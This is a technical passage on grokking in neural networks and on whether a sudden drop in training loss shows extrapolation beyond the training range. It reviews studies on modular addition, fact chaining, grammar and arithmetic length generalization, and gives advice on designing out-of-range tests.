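cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 and 37 differ by 113 and so correspond to the same angle.

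With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's 1. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the internal signals that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

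The same kind of deletion, applied throughout training, showed that the algorithm had developed gradually:

| Passes through the data | Change inside the network | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorises the training pairs | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | builds the rotation algorithm | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | discards the memorised answers | falls suddenly |

The jump therefore came after the network had built the algorithm, when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

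### Whether the held-out cells lie outside the range

Every number in the held-out cells also occurs in training. With a random 30 per cent of the table, the chance that a given number never appears as the first term in training is 0.7¹¹³, or about 3 in 10¹⁸. The training range is therefore 0 to 112, and the jump is an improvement within that range. The network cannot be tested outside this range, because its input layer has no slot for any other number.

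Each held-out pair is a new combination, and in the network's input coordinates every pair lies outside the convex hull of all the others. A supporter of the extrapolation reading could cite both facts. But the researchers picked the training cells at random, so a typical held-out cell has about 34 training cells in its row and 34 in its column. A fair test of new combinations would withhold a whole block of the table, such as all pairs in which both numbers exceed 56.

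The result is still impressive because the network learned the circle during training, whereas in the earlier sine experiment the researchers supplied it as a feature map. But the training examples came from all around the circle, and the rule the network learned covers the whole table, which ends at 112.

### Competing explanations of grokking

Researchers still disagree about why the improvement comes so late. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, which gradually favours the rotation algorithm because that algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. However, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. The numerical spikes discussed earlier may have contributed to the late improvement in such runs.

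Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. When they plotted each loss against the overall size of the weights, the training loss typically looked like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink to the narrower range of sizes in which it also does well on the test data. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Because researchers can add or remove the delay, it is not in itself a sign that the network has discovered a rule.

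*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) challenges the idea that weights have to shrink for a network to generalise. The researchers trained a teacher network until it grokked arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107, partly to imitate the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalised from only 20 per cent of its table, without weight decay and while its weights grew. Networks trained without a teacher failed to generalise from that amount of data, even after 30,000 steps.

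Smaller weights are evidently not necessary for grokking in general. But a teacher provides information that an ordinary run lacks, and Singh and colleagues found that their ordinary runs without weight decay didn't grok within 15,000 steps, even with 30 per cent of the table. Weight decay could still be the main cause when there is no teacher. (They describe the change of modulus as a distribution shift, but the student trained on the new modulus, so its success is also inside the range.)

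*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes that grokking is a phase transition in how gradients for different weights depend on one another. The evidence is thin so far. The main experiment trains and tests the network on all four possible inputs to XOR, so it cannot show delayed success on held-out data. For modular addition, Wang relies on a companion study.

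Other recent work focuses more on the algorithm than on the delay. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking, and the same use of periodic features and trigonometric identities, in a model that works with images of numbers, so the rotation method is not limited to small transformers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different internal mechanisms for the same sums, which means that even perfect accuracy on the table doesn't identify the algorithm.

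### Why steady training produces a sudden fall

Abruptness does not require a complicated rule. A model with two weights already shows it:

y = abx

Suppose the right answer is sx for some fixed number s, and the inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it equals (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at the rates

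da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

The rate for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both barely move while both are small. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Its solution is an S-shaped curve. If s = 1 and u starts at 0.0001, u reaches one half at t = ½ ln 9,999, or about 4.6:

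| Time t | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The loss falls by 1 per cent in the first two units of time and by more than 80 per cent of its starting value between t = 3 and t = 5. Throughout, the model computes a straight line through the origin, and only the slope changes. A model with a single weight, y = wx, learns the same line without a plateau because its error shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time from the start. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes this contrast between deep and shallow linear networks in general.

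The length of the plateau depends on the starting weights and the strength of the relationship. If u starts at 0.000001, the drop comes 2.3 units later, but the model ends up with the same line. With s = 0.25 and u starting at 0.0001 again, u takes about 15.6 units to get halfway to s. When a network learns both relationships independently, its loss drops twice with a plateau in between, even though the data and learning rate stay the same.

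A single adjustable number can be enough for a sudden fall. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, studied a simple system that has to wait for a time T before it switches on. Its one parameter, r, controls the delay, and in the idealised version the loss over the relevant range is

loss = |T − π/(2√r)|

They set T to 100 and started r at ten times its best value. By their formula, the first half of the descent lowers the loss only from about 68 to 64, while the last tenth lowers it from about 50 to near 0. The parameter r moves in one direction throughout, and the system never changes in kind. The loss falls suddenly because the formula is almost flat far from the best value of r and very steep near it.

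### Two targets with the same loss curve

The two-weight model also shows why a sudden drop in loss can't show what happens outside the training range, even when the network has learned exactly the right rule inside it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them a variance of 1, and the right answer in that range is y = x. This training set fits a target that is y = x for every input, but it also fits a sensor that follows the line within the range and stays at its maximum reading above 1.73 and its minimum below −1.73.

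Both targets supply the same training examples. With the same seed, every batch, every gradient and every weight is therefore the same, and the two loss curves coincide at every step, including the plateau and the drop. The validation losses coincide too if the validation sets come from the same range. After training, the model computes y = x to a close approximation:

| x | Model's prediction | Target 1: line | Target 2: sensor |
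|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.73 |

The model extrapolates perfectly if the first target is the true one and fails badly if the second is.

Examining the network's algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues did, provides more information than the curve. Anyone who knows that this model multiplies its input by 1 can predict that it will answer 10 when x is 10. But finding out whether 10 is correct requires either measuring the target there or knowing independently how the target behaves.

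## Studies that measured error inside and outside the range together

Researchers who choose the rule behind a task know the right answer for every input, so they can measure a network's accuracy inside and outside the range throughout training. Several groups have done this, mostly with small transformers and artificial data. In some experiments, accuracy rose both inside and outside the range. In others, it rose only inside, or it rose outside long after accuracy inside the range had levelled off.

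### Chaining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to chain facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, if Ana works for Orbis and Orbis has its office in Lyon, then Ana's employer has its office in Lyon.

They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities and included every fact in training as a plain statement. They also trained the model on two-step questions, but built these from only 95 per cent of the facts and reserved the other 2,000. A new two-step question is therefore inside the training range if it combines facts used in the training questions, and outside it if it combines reserved facts.

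The model, a standard transformer with eight layers, got over 99 per cent of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new in-range questions never exceeded 9.2 per cent. Training for about fifty times as long brought that figure close to 100 per cent, which is grokking again. On outside-range questions, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. (The in-range climb took hundreds of thousands of steps, so it would look sudden only on a chart with a logarithmic axis.)

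Larger models learned in fewer steps but did no better outside the range, and adding entities made no difference either. How quickly in-range accuracy improved depended on the number of two-step training questions per ordinary fact. This number was 7.2 in the main run and could not go much above 19, because each ordinary fact leads to about 19 others. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new in-range questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay disappeared. Accuracy outside the range stayed at zero in every setting, even when training covered nearly all the ordinary combinations.

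To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual values inside the model with values from a slightly different question and recorded how often the answer changed. They found that the trained model's lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the result, such as Orbis. Its upper layers then looked up the second fact, such as the location of Orbis's office. Layers in a standard transformer don't share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact stored in the lower layers before they can use it.

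The model learned this method because it requires storing less. A model that memorises every answer has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step answers, whereas two copies of every fact come to at most 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the smaller total in the long run. But a second copy of a reserved fact would not lower the loss on any training question, so nothing in training pushes the model to create one. The situation was similar for the hidden unit that never switched on during training in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

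Two further findings support this explanation. On outside-range questions, the model still identified the right intermediate entity, so it failed at the second lookup. The explanation also implies that a reserved fact should cause trouble only as the second step. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes work by Ye and colleagues in which models could handle a question whose first fact had never appeared in a two-step training question, but not one whose second fact had never appeared in one.

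### Comparing two facts

The same kind of transformer succeeded outside the range on a task that looks just as hard. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities a value from 1 to 20 on each of 20 attributes, such as age. The model learned all 20,000 values as plain statements, but it trained on comparisons, such as which of two people is younger, for only 90 per cent of them. After long training, it could compare new pairs of those values and also pairs from the remaining 10 per cent.

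The model can compare two values without a second copy of the facts, by looking up both values at the same time in its lower layers and then comparing them in its upper layers. Training stores the reserved values in those lower layers too, because the model has to learn them as plain statements. Once the upper layers can compare two values, they can do so whether the values came from ordinary or reserved facts.

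In a harder version of the task, the researchers left the reserved values out of training altogether. The model could only infer them from comparisons between entities with known and unknown values. It then compared pairs of entities whose values were both unknown with 99.3 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues examined the model's internals and found that it had inferred most of the missing values.

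This is real success outside a stated range, but that range was defined by which facts the comparisons used. The values still ran from 1 to 20. Handling an entity with a value of 21 would be a different kind of extrapolation, and the experiment gives no reason to expect it.

The contrast between the two tasks is useful because the architecture was the same and both in-range results were good. The tasks differed in whether the learned procedure needed reserved facts in a place where training had never stored them, and an in-range accuracy curve doesn't show that difference.

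### Making chained facts work outside the range

If the missing second copy causes the failure, letting the upper layers use the facts in the lower ones should fix it. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four. The model then began to answer outside-range questions, although much later than it began to answer in-range ones.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues built a block of four layers and passed each question through it one, two, four or eight times. They used data of the same size and split as in the original experiment. The one-pass model, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, failed completely outside the range, while the two-pass model had some success. The four-pass model converged after about 2,000 epochs, compared with about 7,000 for the two-pass model.

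The improvement came in three stages. The model first fitted its training examples, then learned to answer new in-range questions, and started to succeed outside the range only when its in-range accuracy was nearly perfect. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the four-layer block, completed only the first two stages. On questions outside the range, it could find the intermediate entity but not the final answer.

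In both models, in-range accuracy rises late and then levels off near 100 per cent. Only one model later succeeds outside the range, however long the other trains. Their architectures, but not their in-range accuracy curves, give a reason to expect this difference.

Shared weights may not be a dependable remedy. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers of this type and found that a late jump to in-range success and a general two-step procedure can each occur without the other.

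Venuto and Venuto closed the gap without changing the architecture. They used a smaller set of 4,000 facts about 200 entities and again reserved 5 per cent of them. They presented every fact both as a plain statement and with a placeholder symbol in front, which put its relation in the position of the second relation in a two-step question. They added no two-step questions about reserved facts. Accuracy outside the range rose late in training and eventually became perfect, whereas with the original data it stayed near zero.

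They then removed parts of the new data to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the training data | Result on two-step questions |
|---|---|
| Only reserved facts appear in the new position | no success outside the range |
| All ordinary facts but only some reserved facts appear in the new position | partial success outside the range |
| All facts appear in the new position, but there are no two-step questions | failure inside and outside the range |

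The first row complicates the storage explanation. Placing the reserved facts in the second position should have made the model more likely to store them where the second lookup happens, but this did not help on its own. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model connects the new format to the two-step procedure only if the ordinary facts appear in both formats. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports the related finding that in-range success depends on two-step training questions that contain the intermediate entities and so align the model's representations.

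The extra data moved the reserved facts inside the training range if the range means "facts that appear in the second position", but not if it means "facts that appear in two-step questions". Under either definition, the original failure was not an inherent limit of the standard transformer. The result also means that changing how the training data present the same facts can determine whether a model extrapolates.

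### Grammar learned after the in-range curve went flat

Accuracy outside the range can improve while accuracy inside it has nowhere left to go. The best-known example concerns a task in which a model turns English statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. Two rules could produce the questions in the training data:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary verb | Move the main clause's auxiliary verb |
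|---|---|---|
| The dog does chase the cats that don't swim. | Does the dog chase the cats that don't swim? | Does the dog chase the cats that don't swim? |
| The dog that doesn't swim does bark. | Doesn't the dog that swim does bark? | Does the dog that doesn't swim bark? |

The training questions all resemble the first row, where the rules agree. The outside-range test uses sentences like the one in the second row, where only the main-clause rule gives correct English. A model that consistently follows the first-verb rule therefore scores 100 per cent inside the range and 0 per cent outside it.

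In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with between 2 and 10 layers on this task for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth. A second task was to change verbs from the past tense to the present, where the model can match the verb either to its subject or to the nearest noun. A third was to close nested brackets in patterns absent from training. In all three, accuracy outside the range kept improving long after in-range accuracy had levelled off.

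Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary transformers fail these grammar tests. They had stopped training when accuracy on the validation set stopped improving, which is normally sensible. Murty and colleagues compared that stopping point with the end of their longer runs. At the best depth, average accuracy outside the range rose from just under 40 per cent to just under 90 on questions, and from just under 50 to just under 80 on tenses. The earlier researchers could not have learned from the validation set that they were stopping too early, because both rules give the right answer on every example in it.

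With extra training, models of intermediate depth usually passed 80 per cent accuracy outside the range, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each model's internal computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. The models at the best depth had the most tree-like computation. Weights grew during training at every depth, so their size did not distinguish the best models. For questions, the researchers scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart but doesn't show that the rest was right.

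The average curves rose gradually, so the gain outside the range was not necessarily a jump. But an average over ten seeds can hide sudden changes in individual runs, and later work found that individual runs can be far from smooth.

### How the training data choose the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked why some runs learn the main-clause rule and others do not. They trained six-layer transformers on the question task with 50 seeds for each version of the data. Every run reached 100 per cent accuracy inside the range, but results outside it depended on a part of the training data that contained no questions.

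The models had to form questions and also copy some statements unchanged. The copied statements could include centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The dog that doesn't swim does bark". When they included none, none of the 50 runs learned the main-clause rule. When they were all centre-embedded, most runs learned it. Copying does not require either rule, but the interruptions make it harder to predict words from their immediate neighbours. To predict such sentences well, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun.

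Small changes to the mixture had large effects. Each data set contained 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy. Replacing 500 centre-embedded statements with simpler ones made the models much less likely to adopt the main-clause rule. When only 500 statements were centre-embedded and the rest were simple, the models consistently scored 0 per cent outside the range because they had adopted the first-verb rule. Without those 500, they scored about 25 per cent, which is what random choice would give, and followed neither rule.

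The variety of sentence structures mattered as well. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements the same but changed how many different grammatical structures they contained:

| Distinct structures among centre-embedded statements | Typical behaviour outside the range |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable, but without a general rule |
| 5 to 20 | large swings during training |
| 50 or more | stable use of the main-clause rule |

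Models trained on sentences with a single structure had perfect accuracy in range. They also applied the main-clause rule to sentences with similar structures, but chose at random on very different ones.

#### Runs that swing between rules

Qin and colleagues measured instability by saving the model every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in outside-range accuracy between consecutive checkpoints:

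total variation = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. If accuracy climbs once from 0 to 100 per cent and stays there, the total variation is about 0.007. If it alternates between 20 and 80 per cent at every checkpoint, the total variation is 0.6.

On the question task with these mixtures, the stable runs ended with either 0 or 100 per cent accuracy outside the range, so each had settled on one of the two rules. The unstable runs ended in between. Mixed training data produced more unstable runs, and in some of them accuracy outside the range kept swinging until the end even though the learning rate was falling. Training loss and in-range accuracy stayed steady throughout.

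In every run on the original question data, outside-range accuracy was 0 per cent when the training loss had finished falling. The drop in loss therefore did not show that the model could handle the new sentences, although some runs learned the right rule later. This late change also depended on the data mixture. According to Qin and colleagues, when the data favour only one rule, the model learns that rule straight away, without a delayed transition.

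### Hundreds of seeds on addition and counting

Ten or even fifty runs give only a rough picture of how much the seed matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 200 seeds for each model size on addition and 250 on counting. In the addition task, the model trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and was tested on 40-digit numbers. It wrote the answer in reverse order, so that it could work out carries as it went, and was given markers showing which digits belonged together. In the counting task, it had to list every whole number between two given numbers. The lists had at most 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

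The researchers trained every model until it converged on the training lengths. At many model sizes, runs with the same architecture, data source and settings then formed two clusters, one that solved most of the longer problems and one that solved few. An average is misleading here because if half the runs score 90 per cent and half score 10, no run scores near the mean of 50.

Two clusters could be an artefact of the scoring, because exact match on a 40-digit answer can turn small differences in accuracy per digit into an apparent split between successes and failures. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure:

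error = average over test problems of the largest loss on any single token of the answer

This measure has no threshold, because a slightly better prediction always gives a slightly lower loss. The researchers took the largest loss in each answer because failures are rare and an average over tokens would hide them. For example, if a model gives the correct digit a probability of 100 per cent at 39 of the 40 positions in an answer and 1 per cent at the other, the average loss is about 0.12 but the largest is 4.6.

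The two clusters remained and were clearest for addition, while the failed counting runs were more spread out. The split between runs is therefore at least partly a difference in what the networks learned. The measure doesn't show what that difference is, and Zhao and colleagues did not work out the algorithms inside the successful and failed models.

#### Minimum depth and chance

Counting models with a single layer were almost perfect on lists of 30, but every seed failed on lists of 60, however wide the researchers made the layer. These runs are the study's clearest example of near-perfect in-range accuracy without extrapolation. With two layers, only about a quarter of the counting runs failed.

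Once a model was large enough to succeed at all, the chance of success on addition mostly grew gradually with its size. Training only one model at each size can make this progress look sudden. If the smaller model lands in the low cluster and the larger one in the high cluster, the chart will seem to show a breakthrough between the two sizes, although the probability of success may have risen only slightly. These jumps occur between models of different sizes, not during a single training run, but relying on one run can mislead in both cases.

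As counting models became wider, their average accuracy on the longer lists first fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a temporary rise in the share of runs that failed.

Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters on the grammar task. With three layers, 80 runs scored around 70 per cent outside the range. With six layers, most runs reached 100 per cent and some scored 0. A larger model was more likely to apply a rule consistently, but the rule was sometimes wrong.

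They also studied a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When a tenth of the data was exam questions, one group of runs scored near zero because it failed to follow the answer format, and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, but the training loss across the same number of seeds formed a single smooth hump. This shows that the overall loss can hide a split in a particular skill, even in a model pretrained on ordinary text. The experiment did not test the model outside its training range, since the training data included questions of the same kind.

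### Borrowing length from a related task

A network that fails on long problems may do better if it is also trained on a related task at that length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task failed on longer additions. The researchers then added training on the two parts of ordinary addition, with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. Some of the resulting models could add numbers of up to 32 digits, although they were trained on full addition only up to 16.

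Long inputs alone did not produce the effect, since the models still failed on long additions when the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers. Cai and colleagues also found transfer between related tasks on strings and mazes. In the addition experiments, transfer was strongest when the longest problems in the two tasks differed in length by no more than a factor of two.

Accuracy on the new lengths was unreliable. The researchers used five seeds with identical data, and some runs transferred much better than others. During training, accuracy on addition followed a different course in each range of lengths:

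| Length of the numbers | Seen in training | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 digits | in addition and the related tasks | rises quickly and stays stable |
| 17 to 32 digits | in the related tasks only | fluctuates widely |
| over 32 digits | in neither | stays low |

Two checkpoints from one run can therefore be equally accurate up to 16 digits but differ greatly in accuracy at 25. Someone who chooses a checkpoint by its in-range score can't tell from that score how well it will extrapolate.

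To look for a cause, Cai and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much performance on each task dropped. When addition and its related task depended on the same heads, accuracy on longer additions was usually higher. This correlation across checkpoints doesn't prove that shared heads cause the transfer, but the pattern was absent for the copying task.

The experiment also helps explain some of the earlier successes. In training, the reserved facts in Wang and colleagues' comparison task appeared as plain statements, the interrupted sentences in the grammar task appeared as statements to copy, and the longer numbers here appeared in related arithmetic. In each case, the training data covered the new inputs in another role, and the network had to connect that role to the task. Such coverage is not always necessary, because some of Zhao and colleagues' addition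 and counting models went beyond the training length without training on a longer task.

### Gains together and apart

None of these experiments produced a network that succeeded outside the range while failing inside it. On tasks like these, poor in-range accuracy is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim of extrapolation, but good in-range accuracy is much weaker evidence for one. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, for example, every run was perfect inside the range, yet some ended at 100 per cent accuracy outside it and others at 0.

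Most of the studies tracked accuracy, and few looked specifically for an abrupt drop in loss. They therefore show that networks can make progress inside the range without similar progress outside it, but not how often a steep drop in loss comes with success outside. Counting the rows below would not give that frequency either, because the researchers chose tasks on which they expected networks to struggle.

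Most of the models were also tiny by current standards, and the tasks had exact rules and clean data. Cai and colleagues did find transfer in a pretrained language model with 360 million weights. After further training, it handled longer additions and mazes better if it had been pretrained for longer on ordinary text. Large models may well extrapolate more often on such tasks, but they would need to be tested outside the training range, because even in these simple settings the outcome depended on the architecture, the data mixture and the seed.

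| Study and task | Model and runs | Boundary of the training range | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chaining facts | 8-layer transformer | facts used in two-step questions (95%) | from 9.2% to nearly 100% | 0% after 2 million steps |
| Wang and colleagues, comparing facts | 8-layer transformer | facts used in comparisons (90%) | succeeds after long training | succeeds after long training |
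| Kohli and colleagues, chaining facts | 4 layers, used up to 8 times | facts used in two-step questions (95%) | nearly 100% | improves later, but fails with a single pass |
| Venuto and Venuto, chaining facts | 8-layer transformer, facts also in second position | facts used in two-step questions (95%) | succeeds | rises late to 100% |
| Murty and colleagues, forming questions | best of several depths, 10 seeds | sentences on which both rules agree | already flat | from under 40% to under 90% on average |
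| Qin and colleagues, forming questions | 6-layer transformer, 50 seeds | sentences on which both rules agree | 100% in every run | 0% to 100%, depending on data and seed |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition | several sizes, 200 seeds each | 35 digits, tested at 40 | trained to convergence | two clusters at many sizes |
| Zhao and colleagues, counting | 1-layer transformers, 250 seeds per size | 30 numbers, tested at 60 | nearly 100% | every run fails |
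| Cai and colleagues, addition with related tasks | 6-layer transformer, 5 seeds | 16 digits for addition, 32 for related tasks | quickly high and stable | fluctuates up to 32 digits, low beyond |

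## Designing a test outside the training range

Suppose a transformer trains on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits, the limit Zhao and colleagues used. After a long plateau its loss drops suddenly, and control runs rule out the learning rate, the data order and the metric as causes. Someone claims that the network has learned to add numbers of any length. The developers have to decide most of how to test this claim before training starts, so that the result cannot influence their choices.

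### Fixing the boundary

The test needs a named property and a boundary. Here the property is the number of digits in the longer of the two numbers, and the boundary is 35. A sum beyond that boundary can still be within the training range for other properties. Two 35-digit numbers can add up to a 36-digit one, so the training data already included 36-digit answers. Zhao and colleagues also put example sums before each training problem, so a single 40-digit sum may take up no more positions than the training sequences did.

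The length of a carry is easier to overlook. For a carry to pass through ten further places, as the carry from the units place does in 99,999,999,999 + 1, the two digits in each of those places must add up to exactly 9. Each place has a 1 in 10 chance of this, so even 30 million random sums would probably contain no carry that long. A model could therefore fail on a 35-digit sum with such a carry, even if it had trained on numbers of that length, because the carry is outside the training range.

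Inputs can also fall outside the training range at either end. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (2023) trained on strings of 6 to 15 symbols and counted both shorter and longer strings as outside the range.

Next, the developers search the training data for anything that crosses the boundary. They have to check the data for every task, not just addition. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, for example, addition stopped at 16 digits but the related tasks went up to 32.

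### Outside by label, inside by content

A test set can fall outside the stated boundary of the training data and still contain little that is new to the model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the energy of forming a material from its elements. They ran over 700 tests, each on a group of materials left out of training, such as all compounds containing magnesium. Researchers in the field often treat such tests as out-of-distribution.

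Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time, a graph neural network explained over 95 per cent of the variance in 85 per cent of the tests. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68 per cent.

To find out why, Li and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the materials, based on the models' internal representations or input features, and measured how densely the training materials covered the area around each test material. About 76 per cent of the magnesium compounds lay in well-covered areas. By contrast, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds lay outside them, and the model explained almost none of the variance for those compounds. Of the structures with five or more elements, 92 per cent fell inside the covered region, although other researchers had presented success on such structures as an emergent ability of deep learning.

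These percentages depend on the map and on the cut-off for counting an area as covered. Balestriero and colleagues found that two-dimensional drawings can make extrapolation look like interpolation, so the 92 per cent may be too high. But the map did separate good predictions from bad ones. For the few oxygen compounds in covered areas, the predictions explained over 90 per cent of the variance.

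*A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2022) recommends the simpler check of comparing the range of each input feature in the training and test data. Developers can do this before training a model, but it misses new combinations of values that are each within the training range.

In the addition example, the equivalent mistake would be to test on new pairs of 35-digit numbers. There are about 10⁷⁰ such pairs, so practically every test pair is new, but none is outside the training range.

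### Distance bins and an in-range control

The developers then divide the outside-range lengths into several bins, such as 36–40, 41–50, 51–70 and 71–100 digits, because models fail at different distances beyond the training range. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that transformers failed at simple string tasks as soon as the input exceeded the longest training length. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, tested them on up to 100, and compared four ways of encoding position. In the best runs, models using three of the encodings became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits, while those using the fourth stayed nearly perfect up to 100. A test that ended at 60 digits would have missed most of this difference.

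A single average over all test lengths does not show at which lengths a model fails. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary addition below 20 digits and tests at every fifth length from 20 to 60. An average accuracy of 50 per cent over these lengths could mean that the model is right half the time at every length, or that it is nearly always right up to 40 digits and nearly always wrong beyond that.

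Each bin also needs enough problems to estimate accuracy precisely. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 for each length, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is 50 per cent. With 100 problems, the standard error would be 5 points.

Longer sums are harder even within the training range. If a model gets each digit right 99.5 per cent of the time, independently, it gets 84 per cent of 35-digit answers fully right but only 70 per cent of 70-digit ones. Comparing 70-digit sums with an average over all training lengths would exaggerate the effect of leaving the training range, because that average includes easy sums of two or three digits. Held-out sums of 31 to 35 digits are a fairer control.

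The closest control for difficulty is to give the same outside-range test to a reference model of the same design that trained on sums of up to 100 digits. If the reference model also fails, the problem may be the architecture or the way the sums are written, and the result shows little about extrapolation. For example, when Zhou and colleagues removed the markers that show which digits belong together, models using two of the four position encodings did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were inside the training range.

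### Checkpoints and scores

Developers don't know in advance when the loss will drop, so they save checkpoints at regular intervals. They later score the last checkpoint before the drop, one or two during it, the first one after it, and several more up to the end of training. Without a score from before the drop, they could not tell whether the model's performance outside the training range changed with the loss.

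Training should continue well past the drop, because Murty and colleagues found that accuracy outside the range can improve long after in-range accuracy levels off. It can also get worse. When Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on data with no fluorine compounds, the error on fluorine compounds fell for 20 rounds of training and then rose, while the in-range error kept falling. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on long sums varied greatly between training steps.

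When results fluctuate like this between checkpoints, anyone who picks a checkpoint afterwards can find one that makes the model look better. Developers should therefore decide in advance which checkpoint they will judge the model by, usually the last one after a fixed number of steps. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, applies this rule when researchers use data from the test domain to choose between models, so that they cannot also use those data to decide when to stop training.

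A test should report a continuous score alongside exact-match accuracy, such as the largest loss on any digit, which Zhao and colleagues used. Exact match gives an answer with one wrong digit the same score as a string of random digits. In the 100-digit tests by Zhou and colleagues, over 90 per cent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers.

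A model may also end its answer too early. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, models that had to copy a long string stopped too soon, but the part they produced was correct. When they had to reverse the string, even the part they produced was wrong. Blocking the symbol that ends an answer could show whether a model can continue correctly, but it might not undo all the effects of training the model to predict that symbol. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) forced all their models to produce answers of the correct length. Those that had never been trained to predict the end still extrapolated better, in one task to lengths ten times those in training. Learning to predict the end had apparently changed how the other models represented position.

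The continuous score cannot replace accuracy. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports data sets on which accuracy and loss outside the training range both rose during training. This can happen when a model becomes overconfident.

### How many runs

Someone who only wants to know whether one particular network extrapolates can test that network. But the claim that a sudden drop is a sign of extrapolation is about training runs in general, and Zhao and colleagues found that runs with the same settings can split into successes and failures. If a share q of runs extrapolates, the chance that n independent runs all fail is

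(1 − q)ⁿ

If a method succeeds in a quarter of runs (q = 1/4), the chance that five runs all fail is 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent. That chance falls to 5.6 per cent with ten runs and 4.2 per cent with eleven, so eleven runs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

| Share of runs that extrapolate | Chance that five runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
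|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 5 |
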